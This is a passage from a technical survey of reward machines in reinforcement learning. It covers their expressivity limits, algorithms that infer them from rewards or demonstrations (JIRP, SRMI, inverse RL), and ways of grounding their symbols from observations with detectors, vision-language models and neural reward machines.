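- **Discounted logic.** In the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues, temporal operators expire at random, so "always" means "until a random deadline". Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, discount the formula itself, and translate it into a reward machine when all its discount factors are the same.
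- **Knowledge about the environment.** If the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below one in a thousand, 5,000 steps without a fall leave less than a 1 per cent chance that the platform is bad. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) instead let the number of samples depend on how quickly a policy comes to satisfy the objective.

Bourel and colleagues' regret bounds for tasks without episodes also rely on such an assumption, because they depend on the diameter of the product MDP, which is infinite if the environment contains a trap.

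### What memory cannot fix

A reward machine's memory removes some of the limits of ordinary rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, it identifies tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

In a small example, a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and each room has a red and a blue button. The robot may use either colour as long as it always uses the same one. If always pressing red is optimal, red must give at least as much reward as blue in each room. If always pressing blue is also optimal, blue must give at least as much as red. The two buttons therefore give the same reward in each room, and a robot that mixes colours does just as well. A reward machine prevents this by remembering the last colour and giving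 a reward of 1 for repeating it.

Other tasks cannot be expressed by a reward even with unlimited memory. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that a single Markovian reward cannot express most tasks in those three classes. Memory helps with some of them, but a reward computed from the history still cannot rank a random choice between two policies above both of them. If an agent flips a coin at the start to choose between the two, its expected return is the average of theirs.

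**Several objectives.** Suppose one person wants coffee, another wants mail, and the agent has time for only one delivery. The designer wants to maximize the smaller of the two expected numbers of deliveries. Always delivering coffee scores 0, as does always delivering mail, while choosing between them by coin flip scores 0.5. The coin flip should therefore rank above both other policies, but no reward machine can produce that ranking, even with counters or a stack.

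**Risk.** Suppose an agent can either deliver 4 coffees for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 9, which averages 4.5. A cautious designer might value n coffees at √n, which gives 2 for the certain option and 1.5 for the gamble. A machine with a counter can express this by giving a reward of √n − √(n − 1) for the nth coffee. But it cannot express a preference for low variance as such. Always delivering 0 and always delivering 2 both have a variance of 0, while a coin flip between them has a variance of 1. The coin flip should therefore rank below both policies, but its expected return is the average of theirs, so it cannot be lower than both.

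A modal task concerns what is possible, such as "always be able to get back to the charger". Two robots can have identical histories while only one of them still has a way back, so the history alone does not determine whether a robot has met the requirement. A designer who knows the map can add a proposition for "the charger is still reachable". If the map is unknown, the agent has to learn which squares have a way back before the reward can be computed.

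## Can the machine be inferred from experience or demonstrations?

An agent without a reward machine can try to infer one from the labels and rewards it records. Suppose an agent in the office gridworld has recorded three short episodes. Each entry lists the labels in order and then the reward for the last step. All earlier rewards were 0.

- (office: 0)
- (coffee, office: 1)
- (office, coffee: 0)

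A machine with one state always gives the same reward for "office", so it cannot fit both the first trace and the second. A two-state machine can fit both if it starts in u₀, gives 0 for "office" there, moves to u₁ on "coffee", and gives 1 for "office" in u₁. The third trace rules out a machine that gives 1 once both events have happened in either order.

Eight two-state transition graphs fit the traces. After "office" in u₀, the machine could stay in u₀ or move to u₁, and the traces do not determine where it goes from u₁. An episode in which the agent visited the office twice without coffee and earned 0 both times would rule out half of these graphs.

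This reasoning and every method below that uses labels need the labels to be correct. If a detector misses the coffee in one episode, the agent may record the same labels for a delivery that earned 1 and an empty-handed visit that earned 0. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), in which the agent learns both the machine and the meaning of its symbols, notes that there may be no reward machine that fits the rewards while the estimated labels are wrong.

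### Learning the machine and the policy together

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of inference into an algorithm called JIRP. The agent knows the propositions but not the machine. It starts with a guess, the hypothesis machine, and repeats four steps:

1. Run an episode of QRM with the hypothesis machine, and record the labels and rewards.
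2. Compute the rewards that the hypothesis machine gives for the same labels. If they match the recorded ones, start the next episode.
3. If they do not match, store the trace as a counterexample.
4. Find the smallest machine that gives the right rewards on every stored trace. Make it the new hypothesis and restart the Q-functions.

The fourth step uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. For k = 1, then 2, and so on, the algorithm writes a formula that has a solution only if some machine with k states fits the traces. It builds the machine from the first solution it finds. Deciding whether a k-state machine exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The language-model advice in LARL-RM narrows the same kind of search.

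The machine has to be the smallest one that fits the stored traces, because a large enough machine can fit any consistent set. A machine with a separate state for every prefix of every stored trace would fit them all but predict nothing about new traces. The convergence proof also relies on minimality. The true machine always fits the stored traces, so the hypothesis never has more states than the true machine. Only finitely many machines are that small, and each counterexample permanently rules out the hypothesis it contradicts, so the hypothesis eventually stops changing.

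The final hypothesis is only guaranteed to be right if episodes are long enough to expose any remaining error. Xu and colleagues prove that episodes of 2^(|S|+1) · (|U|+1) − 1 steps are long enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and |U| the number of states in the true machine. For a two-state machine on a map of 100 squares, this is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ steps.

A simpler argument gives a far smaller number. The shortest path that exposes an error never returns to the same square with both machines in the same states, because removing the loop would give a shorter path that still exposes the error. There are 100 · 2 · 2 = 400 combinations of square, true state and hypothesis state, so 400 steps are enough.

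#### What JIRP learned

For their experiments, Xu and colleagues replaced the SAT solver with a faster heuristic. It builds a tree with one state for each prefix of the stored traces, then merges states as long as the resulting machine still fits the traces. The merged machine may not be the smallest, so the convergence guarantee no longer holds. They also collected counterexamples over 30 or 100 episodes before each new inference, and kept the Q-functions of states that were equivalent in the old and new machines.

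In one task, a car had to reach its destination while obeying right-of-way rules. It had to stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not at all on priority roads. In ten runs per task, JIRP found optimal policies within 100,000 steps here, 150,000 in the office gridworld and 400,000 in a Minecraft-like world.

Neither baseline matched this. In the car task, their rewards stayed near zero for two million steps. But one of them, Q-learning with an extra bit for each proposition that had ever been true, had the wrong kind of memory. Once the car has stopped at any intersection, the bit stays on, so it cannot show whether the car has stopped at the current one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how JIRP would fare against an agent with adequate memory.

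The machine that JIRP inferred in the car task differed from the true one, but the two gave the same rewards on every label trace that could occur on that map. Observed rewards cannot distinguish between machines that agree on every trace the map allows. For example, if the task is to bring coffee to an office and the only way in leads past the coffee machine, every trace that reaches the office has "coffee" before "office". A one-state machine that gives a reward for "office" then fits perfectly. On a map with a second entrance, the same machine would also give a reward for reaching the office without coffee.

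JIRP also doesn't help the agent find its first reward. Until the agent receives a nonzero reward, the smallest consistent machine has one state and always outputs a reward of 0, so it doesn't indicate that coffee matters.

### Logical rules and active queries

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2020) infer subgoal automata by inductive logic programming, which searches for a short set of logical rules that explains the examples. A rule for the coffee task might be "move from u₀ to u₁ if coffee is true and decoration is false". According to *Learning Reward Machines*, the method also searches for the smallest machine consistent with the rewards and adds reward shaping to encourage exploration.

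Other researchers let the learner choose its evidence. They build on L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks for the output on a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample. In the opening example, (office, office) would be a useful membership query because the remaining machines assign it different rewards.

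Reinforcement learning usually has no such teacher. To answer the query, the agent has to produce the label sequence itself. This may take many attempts if its movements are unreliable, and it may be impossible on some maps. Researchers have adapted L* to settings with a known environment model, with expert demonstrations, and with neither. Some of these methods steer exploration towards finding errors in the current machine.

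### Learned machines as memory

The smallest machine that reproduces the rewards can be useless if the agent sees only part of the environment. In the cookie domain from *Learning Reward Machines*, three rooms open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1.

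A one-state machine that pays 1 for "ate a cookie" reproduces every reward. But an agent in the hallway also needs to remember whether it has pressed the button and which rooms it has checked. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for a machine that predicts what the agent will observe next. They call a machine perfect if

Pr(o′, r | whole history) = Pr(o′, r | o, u, a),

where o is the present observation, u the machine state, a the action and o′ the next observation. An optimal policy that uses only o and u is then optimal for the original problem. The perfect machine for the cookie domain has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

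Predicting whole observations would be expensive, especially for images, so the method predicts only which labels can come next. For each machine state u and present label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that have ever followed. The search minimises

Σ log |N(u, σ)|,

summed over all steps in the recorded traces, with a limit on the number of states. The sum is small when the machine state rules out many continuations.

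In the hallway, for example, a one-state machine has to allow five next labels: the orange room, and the green and blue rooms each with or without a cookie. If the machine state records that the cookie is in the blue room, only three remain: orange, green without a cookie, and blue with one. This lowers the penalty for each such step from log 5 (about 1.61) to log 3 (about 1.10).

The agent first takes 200,000 random steps and learns a machine from them. It then trains a policy, searching for a better machine whenever it observes a label that did not occur in that situation in the data used to learn the current machine. If it finds one, it retrains the policy from scratch.

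These sets of possible labels also reduce the bias that counterfactual updates introduce when the agent cannot see the full state. The agent reuses a step for machine state u only if the resulting label belongs to N(u, σ), so finding a cookie in the green room does not update the policy for the state "cookie in the blue room".

#### Results against recurrent networks

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method in the cookie domain and two others with the same layout. In the symbol domain, a sign in one room shows which symbol the agent should go to. In the two-keys domain, the agent has to open two doors but can carry only one key at a time. Three of the comparison agents, A3C, ACER and PPO, used LSTMs, a kind of recurrent neural network that summarises the history. A fourth, double DQN, received the last ten observations.

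Agents with learned reward machines reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close in the symbol domain. In the two-keys domain, the version with counterfactual updates ended with much better policies than the version without them. The comparison agents beat a random policy but made little progress in any of the three domains.

The reporting favoured the comparison agents, since the graphs show their best run but the median of 30 runs for the new method. The comparison agents also received the labels as inputs. But the three recurrent learners date from 2016 and 2017, and in all three domains the agent needs to remember only a few discrete facts about other rooms, which are exactly the facts the propositions record.

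The search criterion can also miss events that affect the agent's chance of success. In one constructed example, a hidden force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button turns the force off. Pressing the button changes how likely the agent is to reach the cookie, but the same labels remain possible. Remembering the press does not reduce Σ log |N(u, σ)|, so the criterion does not favor a machine that records it.

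### Noisy rewards with correct labels

JIRP assumes that the same label trace always earns the same rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives a mining example in which an agent collects equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices vary. If two identical traces earn 0.95 and 1.02, no ordinary reward machine fits both. If the traces differ in some irrelevant way, JIRP can add states to account for the price difference, so the machine grows as it fits the noise.

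A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards on each transition, while its state changes remain deterministic. Two such machines lead to the same optimal policy if their average rewards agree on every label trace, so the learner only has to find the averages. (Noise in the labels is a different problem, which methods such as Prob-IRM address.)

SRMI, the learning algorithm, requires a known bound ε on the noise. A machine fits a trace if every recorded reward is within ε of the machine's average for that step. When a trace does not fit, SRMI first tries to adjust the averages without changing the machine's graph. If this fails, it solves for a new smallest machine, with the averages as additional unknowns. It then re-estimates each average as the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards recorded for that transition.

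Suppose gold sells for between 0.9 and 1.1 and platinum for between 1.0 and 1.2, with ε = 0.1. A single average can fit both metals as long as all recorded prices lie within 0.2 of each other. Once gold has sold for 0.95 and platinum for 1.18, the two metals need separate averages, and therefore separate machine states if both sales produce the same label.

The method fails when every value of one noisy reward could also have come from another. For example, prices spread evenly between 0 and 1 average 0.5, while prices between 0.1 and 0.2 average 0.15. With ε = 0.5, the learner would never separate the two, because every price from the narrower range also fits the wider one. Corazza and colleagues assume that such cases do not occur, and under that assumption they prove that SRMI converges to an optimal policy.

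Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with JIRP and with a simpler method that repeats each unexpected trajectory several times and averages the rewards. In the mining task, SRMI reached an optimal policy first, and JIRP timed out as it tried to infer larger and larger machines. In a crop-farming task, the averaging method needed five samples of each trajectory and got stuck because the same trajectory rarely recurred. When they removed the noise, all three methods did equally well, so allowing for noise did not slow learning in these tasks.

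### What an expert's behaviour reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) apply it to reward machines in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*. Their learner has a model of the environment and observes the labels and the expert's actions, but not the rewards or the machine state.

The method relies on the fact that if the expert acts differently on the same square after two label histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. In the corridor between the coffee machine and the office, the expert heads for the office only after "coffee", so the machine must have different states for the empty history and for "coffee". An expert may also act the same way in two different machine states, so matching actions do not show that the states are the same.

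The learner collects all pairs of histories that must lead to different states, and a SAT solver finds the smallest machine that satisfies these constraints. A standard inverse-reinforcement-learning method then assigns rewards to the machine's transitions so that the expert's behaviour is optimal.

The expert in this theory maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. It therefore gives every action some probability, with better actions more likely, and eventually visits every history that the environment allows. Shehab and colleagues prove that the learner recovers a machine equivalent to the true one if it knows the expert's action probabilities for all histories of up to |S| · k² labels, where k is an upper limit on the number of machine states. The proof removes loops in the same way as the 400-step argument for JIRP. Much shorter histories were enough in three of their four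 examples:

| Task | Environment states | Sufficient length | Length used | Machines found | SAT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 256 | 6 | the true one | 0.8 s |
| The same patrol with a hallway | 9 | 144 | 9 | the true one | 2.9 s |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements in order | 60 | 540 | 9 | the true one | 0.6 s |
| Stack blocks in two arrangements and avoid another | 60 | 960 | 8 | over 1,000 | 0.5 s |

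"The true one" means a machine with the right states and transitions, though the states may have different names. Adding the hallway required longer histories because the agent passes through it between rooms. The first row is also based on the assumption that repeating a label never changes the machine's state. Without that assumption, the solver had to handle 168,341 pairs of histories instead of 7,264, and took 7 seconds.

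#### When different machines explain the same behaviour

The last task in the table shows a limit on what can be inferred from behaviour. If the robot builds both arrangements without passing through the forbidden one, it earns 1 at every later step. If it passes through the forbidden one, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so the expert acts at random, and its behaviour from then on looks the same after success as after failure.

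More than 1,000 machines fit when four states are allowed, but with three the solver found only one, apart from renamed copies. Three states are enough because success and failure can share a state if the rewards for entering it differ. With γ = 0.9, a single reward of 10 is worth the same as a reward of 1 at every step forever. The three-state machine fits the behaviour equally well, but a person reading its states may not be able to tell whether the robot has succeeded.

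The rewards are ambiguous too. Adding potential-based shaping to a machine changes its rewards but not the expert's behaviour, so observing the expert cannot show which version the expert had. Shehab and colleagues therefore aim only for a policy-equivalent machine, one that would produce the same behaviour in the same environment. Like the one-state machine that gives a reward for "office", it may produce different behaviour in another environment.

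Exact action probabilities are a strong requirement. Suppose an expert turns left 48 times out of 100 after one history and 53 times out of 100 after another. The difference could easily be chance, but a learner that treated it as real would add an unnecessary state. A human demonstrator might also be inconsistent or make mistakes. A later paper by the same researchers says that the published version of the method includes a way to handle estimation error.

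### Inference without labels

The later paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), removes the labels as well. The learner receives only the environment states the expert has passed through and how the expert acts afterwards. The SAT solver finds a label for every environment state together with the machine's transitions.

In a warehouse gridworld with 16 squares, the expert repeatedly went to a pickup point and then a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. From histories of up to nine squares, the solver found 12 solutions, which differed only in the names of the machine states and labels. Each solution gave the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone their own labels and grouped all the other squares together. In the four-room patrol task, the solver found 36 solutions, which recovered the rooms and the machine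 except for the names of the states and labels.

The solver can group four squares under one label, but it cannot determine that a person would call them "room A". It also needs discrete states that it can recognise when the expert returns to them. Connecting such groups to camera images is a separate problem.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. In the patrol task, histories of up to nine squares produced 414 million pairs that require different machine states. Storing them took about 25 GB, but Shehab and colleagues gave the solver only a random sample.

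#### Choosing which histories to ask about

To reduce this cost, they let the learner ask how the expert would act after particular histories. The learner first solves the problem for short histories, which leaves many candidate machines. It then looks for two longer histories that lead to the same machine state according to half the candidates and to different states according to the other half. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the learner can discard the candidates that gave the same state for both. If the expert acts the same way, the learner can discard nothing, because different machine states can produce the same behaviour.

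In the patrol task, histories of up to six squares left 1,152 candidates. The learner then queried 250 pairs at each additional length, using 200 candidates to choose them. By length 13, it had narrowed the candidates to the 36 correct solutions in 96.6 per cent of 30 trials. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 candidates remained.

| Method | Longest history | Pairs stored | Memory for pairs | Total time |
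|---|---|---|---|---|
| All histories | 9 | 414 million | 24.8 GB | 7,186 s |
| Chosen histories | 13 | 292,000 | 0.15 GB | 3,545 s |

The memory saving is much larger than the time saving, because solving the initial six-square problem already takes 2,350 seconds. Asking questions also requires an expert who can respond to any history. A robot's existing control program might do this, but a fixed set of recordings cannot. Shehab and colleagues describe the method as a foundation rather than a complete practical solution.

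### How large a machine can these methods find?

The patrol machine has four states and uses four room labels, and one version adds a label for the hallway. The mining machine that Corazza and colleagues inferred from noisy rewards has five states and five propositions. In *Learning Reward Machines*, the cookie domain has seven propositions and the searches allowed up to ten states.

The number of candidate machines grows very quickly with the number of states and labels. A machine with k states and m possible labels has k^(km) possible transition functions, which is about 4.3 billion for four states and four labels, and 10⁷⁰ for ten states and seven labels.

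Toro Icarte and colleagues compared four ways to search for memory machines on 120 problems, with ten minutes for each. Two exact methods, mixed-integer programming and constraint programming, can prove that a solution is optimal given enough time. The other two methods started from a random machine and changed one transition at a time. Constraint programming usually did best with up to 10,000 recorded steps. With 100,000 or a million steps, local search with random restarts usually found the best machine. It took less than 2.5 minutes on a million steps, using 62 parallel workers.

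This speed depends partly on compressing the traces by removing consecutive repetitions of the same label, which reduced a million steps to between about 26,000 and 49,000. The compression loses information if the task depends on how long something lasts, as with the car that must stop for exactly one time unit.

More propositions make each step of the local search slower. With ten states and 20 different labels, there are 1,800 ways to change one transition, and the search evaluates each of them on the recorded traces before making a change. The 1,024-state machine for ten subgoals in any order has roughly a hundred times as many states as these experiments allowed.

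## How do the symbols get their meaning from pixels and sensors?

In most experiments the simulator supplies the labels. It already stores the position of every coffee machine, so a few lines of code can report "coffee" without error. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* notes that nearly all deep reinforcement learning with formal languages relies on hand-written detectors of this kind. Parac and colleagues point out that the detectors GPT-4o wrote for ARM-FM also depend on the environment's source code.

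A robot with a camera has no such variable to read. Even in simulation, somebody has to write the labelling function. Krug and Neider (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that standard environments return only an observation and a reward, so each one needs a labelling function before a reward machine can run there. Whoever writes the function also has to anticipate the tasks. If a task gives a reward for reaching one particular square and no proposition identifies that square, a simple reward machine cannot express the task, even though the reward is Markovian.

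Researchers have tried several ways of getting labels from observations. They differ in how much a person has to supply:

| Approach | What people supply | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Train a detector on labelled recordings | the machine, and recordings with a label for every step | the labelling function |
| Use a pretrained vision-language model | the machine, a description of each proposition, and some labels to measure errors | nothing, or a faster copy of the detector |
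| Learn the symbols from rewards | the machine, and rewards for partial progress | the labelling function |
| Learn the symbols and the machine from rewards | rewards, and the number of symbols and states | the labelling function and the machine |
| Test the numbers in the observation directly | rewards, and a template for the tests | the tests and the machine |

### Detectors trained on labelled recordings

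Ground-Compose-Reinforce (GCR) starts from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Every step carries the correct set of propositions, but there are no rewards. The method has three stages:

1. Ground: a neural network learns to predict which propositions are true in an environment state, with one yes-or-no output for each.
2. Compose: a person writes any reward machine over those propositions.
3. Reinforce: the agent acts in the environment. After each step the network labels the new state, the machine changes state and outputs a reward, and PPO updates the policy π(a | s, u).

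The agent scores itself, so it can train on a task that nobody has programmed into the environment, but it can also be wrong about how well it is doing. If the network labels red circles as red triangles, the agent will learn to visit a red circle when the task calls for a red triangle, and give itself full reward. The experiments therefore measured final performance with the correct labels, which the agent could not see.

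#### A potential that depends on where the agent is

Automated shaping uses only the machine state, so it doesn't guide the agent towards the next event. GCR builds a potential that also depends on the environment state. For each proposition x, it learns a value function V_x(s), the expected discounted return of a small task that gives a reward of 1 when x becomes true and then ends. With γ = 0.9, V_red is 0.81 when the nearest red object is three steps away. GCR also learns a value function for "not x". It learns both from the same recordings, without taking any new steps in the environment.

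The agent then combines these values according to the structure of the machine:

- For "x and y", it takes the smaller of the two values.
- For "x or y", it takes the larger.
- For a transition from u to u′ with condition φ and reward r, it computes V_φ(s) · (r + γ · v(u′)), where v(u′) comes from value iteration on the machine alone.
- For the pair ⟨s, u⟩, it takes the highest value among the transitions that leave u.

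(The third rule has an extra term if the machine gives a reward for staying in u.) Five propositions allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, logically different transition conditions. GCR needs only ten value functions to estimate a value for each of them.

The estimates can be far off. Suppose the next goal is a red triangle eight steps away, while a red circle is three steps away and a blue triangle four. V_red is 0.81 and V_triangle is 0.73, so the rule for "and" gives 0.73, but the true value is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A step towards the other two objects can raise the estimate even if it leads away from the red triangle. The rule for "and" can only overestimate. The rule for "or" can only underestimate, because going for whichever comes first can be quicker than going for either one alone. Parac and colleagues use the same rules and attribute occasional misleading rewards in two of their tasks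 to the rule for "and".

In potential-based shaping, a bad potential can slow learning but cannot change the best policy. The GCR experiments lost this guarantee by adding λ(v′ − v) to the reward instead of λ(γv′ − v), where v and v′ are the estimates before and after the step and λ is a weight. They used this version because it worked much better in practice. With discounting, however, an agent can increase its return by approaching a goal and then retreating, because the later loss is discounted more than the gain. For λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, gaining 0.5 and losing it ten steps later adds about 0.05 to the return. That is small next to a reward of 1 for finishing the task, but it might matter when rewards are small and episodes are long.

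#### Results in a gridworld and with a robot arm

GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 gridworld with three triangles and three circles in red, green and blue, placed at random in each episode. Its five propositions are the three colours and two shapes. The recordings were 5,000 episodes of 100 random steps each. In DrawerWorld, a simulated robot arm handles two drawers and three boxes, and the propositions cover which drawers are open, which boxes the arm is holding and which box is in which drawer. For its recordings, a person steered the arm through 350 episodes and never deliberately handled more than one box per episode.

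The three comparison methods learned about whole tasks instead of single symbols. One learned to imitate the recordings, given a temporal-logic description of each. Another was given all the test tasks in advance, learned to predict their rewards, and then trained an agent on those predictions. The third imitated only the recordings that had earned a reward on the test task. All three used recurrent networks to remember earlier observations.

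The table gives the average return with correct labels over five runs:

| Task | Best recording | GCR | GCR without shaping | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Repeat that round as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0.04 |
| Visit all six objects, red before blue before green | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Visit red, blue and green objects in order, never a triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
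| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The first four tasks are in GeoGrid and the other two in DrawerWorld. GCR agents also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recording showed this. In DrawerWorld, shaping turned complete failure into success, because an arm that moves at random almost never opens a drawer or lifts a box. A potential based on the machine state alone also led to a return of 0 there, although it was enough for the first GeoGrid task.

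Only about 4 per cent of the random GeoGrid episodes completed the first task, so the comparison methods, which learn from whole-task outcomes, had only about 200 successes among 5,000 episodes. Examples of "the agent is at a red object" were far more common, and GCR is meant to exploit this advantage. Recordings with more successes would probably have narrowed the gap. In DrawerWorld, the agent trained on predicted rewards found behaviour that its reward model scored highly but that earned almost no reward under the correct labels.

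In both domains, the agent receives structured data rather than camera images. A GeoGrid "image" is an 8 × 8 grid with six channels that already mark the colour and shape in each square and the agent's position. A DrawerWorld observation is a list of 78 numbers for the positions of the objects and the gripper. A hand-written function produced the labels in both sets of recordings. GCR trains the agent without that function, but preparing the data still required it. People could label the recordings instead, although at one second per step the GeoGrid set would take about 139 hours.

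### Can a pretrained model recognise the events?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, and its training on very large collections of both has already taught it what a drawer or a red ball looks like. *RM-VLM*, the paper by Parac and colleagues that also generates machines from English, uses Gemma-4-31B as an event detector without further training. For each recorded episode and each proposition, the method prompts the model for the steps at which the proposition holds.

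Querying a model of this size at every training step would take too much computation, so for agents that learn by acting, Parac and colleagues train a small classifier on the model's answers and use that instead. In GeoGrid, agents with this classifier ended up performing as well on all four tasks as agents whose classifier was trained on correct labels. So for simple images, the pretrained model could replace the hand-written function that GCR needed.

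#### How accurate are the labels?

Raw accuracy can mislead when events are rare. If an agent picks up the red ball on one step in 500, a detector that never reports the event is right 99.8 per cent of the time but useless to a reward machine. Comparing agents trained with the model's labels to agents trained with perfect ones is more informative.

Parac and colleagues made this comparison in GeoGrid and two other domains. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the agent sees a 3D room from its own viewpoint and collects balls and boxes. OGBench-Scene has a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. When agents treated every label from the model as correct, their success rates in GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup stayed within 3 percentage points of those with perfect labels. Even with perfect labels, agents failed in about a quarter of episodes or more on three of the four MiniWorld-Pickup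 tasks, so errors in event detection can't explain those failures.

The robot scenes were harder to label. Agents that treated the labels as correct opened both the drawer and the window in 59 per cent of episodes, compared with 98 per cent for agents given perfect labels. For closing and locking both, the figures were 16 and 97 per cent. Keeping a belief over machine states eliminated the first gap and about half of the second. Only the locking task requires the model to detect that the drawer and the window are closed, which it did less reliably than it detected anything else. Parac and colleagues conclude that the method works best when each proposition corresponds to something visually unambiguous.

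The method still needs some hand labelling, because the belief calculation uses the model's true and false positive rates for each proposition, which Parac and colleagues estimate from a small set of correctly labelled trajectories.

#### Why not ask the model about the whole task?

A vision-language model could also judge the agent's progress directly. Parac and colleagues tested two such methods, one that estimates progress from shuffled frames and one that judges whether the task is complete. On the GeoGrid task of visiting three triangles in order, agents trained on these judgements succeeded in 31 and 14 per cent of episodes, while agents with the reward machine always succeeded.

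A separate test suggests that the reason is memory. In 200 episodes where an agent took the best route to a triangle and then to a circle, Parac and colleagues measured how closely the model's progress estimates followed the true order of the frames. The correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.54 for the ordinary images and 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, so that each image showed what the agent had already done. It rose to 0.99 when the method split each episode at the moment the agent reached the triangle and judged the two parts separately. A single image of an agent between two objects does not show which of them it has visited, but a machine state records this.

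### Learning the symbols from rewards

An agent may have a reward machine but no labels and no pretrained detector. For example, the machine may require it to reach a "pickaxe", a "door" and "lava" without specifying what any of them looks like. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) trains a detector for this situation from the rewards the agent receives.

The detector is a neural network that gives each symbol a probability g_p(s), where exactly one symbol is true at each step and "empty square" counts as a symbol. Because the symbol is uncertain, the machine state is too. If q(u) is the probability that the machine is in state u, then after a step to s the new probability is

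q′(u′) = Σ g_p(s) · q(u),

summed over all pairs of a symbol p and a state u for which p takes the machine from u to u′. The rewards attached to the machine states then give a probability for each possible reward. Training compares this prediction with the reward the agent actually received, and adjusts the detector to make the observed reward more likely.

In the coffee task without decorations, an agent might visit two squares, where the detector gives the first a 0.7 probability of being "coffee" and the second a 0.9 probability of being "office". The machine is in u₁ with probability 0.7 after the first square, so the predicted probability of a reward after the second is 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.63. If the agent receives a reward of 1, the training loss is −log 0.63, or about 0.46. Raising the first probability to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.21, so the update pushes the detector towards "coffee"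 for the first square, although nobody has labelled it.

The agent alternates between the two kinds of learning. Its policy takes the environment state and the estimated probabilities of the reward machine's states as input, and at regular intervals the agent retrains the detector on its recorded episodes. The first estimates are almost random because the detector starts with random weights.

#### The rewards have to mark partial progress

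This procedure hardly works when the only reward comes at the end. The machine for visiting the pickaxe, door and lava in any order has eight states, one for each subset of places visited. An unsuccessful episode earns 0 at every step, so the detector learns almost nothing from it. A successful episode shows that the last square was one of the three places, but not which one or where the other two were.

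Umili and colleagues therefore assume a reward that rises as the machine gets closer to its final state, which gives four levels in this task. This is a strong assumption because the environment has to detect that the agent has reached its first new place in order to reward it for doing so. In the experiments, the simulator did this. On a physical robot, a person or another detector would have to do it, and it might be just as easy for them to supply the labels.

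Umili and colleagues tested the method in a small Minecraft-like gridworld with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. The agent saw its coordinates in one version and a 64 × 64 pixel colour picture in the other. Over five runs per task, agents with a neural reward machine collected more reward than agents with a recurrent network and somewhat less than agents with a reward machine and correct labels. With coordinates, the neural reward machine agents collected almost as much as those with correct labels.

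### Symbols that rewards cannot distinguish

Earning the right reward does not prove that the detector has learned the right symbols. Consider the machine for bringing both coffee and mail to the office, collected in either order. A detector that labels every coffee machine "mail" and every mail room "coffee" predicts every reward correctly:

| The agent visits | Correct symbols | Swapped symbols | Reward at the office, either way |
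|---|---|---|---|
| coffee machine, mail room, office | coffee, mail, office | mail, coffee, office | 1 |
| mail room, coffee machine, office | mail, coffee, office | coffee, mail, office | 1 |
| coffee machine, office | coffee, office | mail, office | 0 |
| mail room, office | mail, office | coffee, office | 0 |

More experience cannot fix this, because both readings give the same reward in every possible episode. Nothing in training favors either one, so a detector that starts with random weights may well learn the swapped version half the time. In the plain coffee task, by contrast, coffee and the office play different roles. Swapping them would turn a successful delivery into "office, coffee", for which the machine gives 0. The actual reward is 1, so the mismatch would reveal the error.

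Umili and colleagues call a renaming of the symbols an unremovable reasoning shortcut if the machine gives the same rewards before and after the renaming on every sequence. The renaming may give several symbols the same name. No amount of data can rule out such a renaming. In the task of visiting the pickaxe, door and lava, the three places can exchange names in six ways. The gem and the empty square have no effect on the machine, so each of them can take either of those two names. This gives 6 · 2 · 2 = 24 readings that fit all the rewards, only one of which is correct.

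A designer can count these readings before training because they depend only on the machine. The algorithm by Umili and colleagues starts with every possible renaming, tests them on longer and longer sequences, and discards each one as soon as it changes a reward. It takes less than a second on their tasks, compared with about seven minutes for a method that checks every renaming in full. Of the 3,125 renamings of five symbols, an average of 27 remained for tasks that only required visiting places, and 6 for tasks that also had places to avoid.

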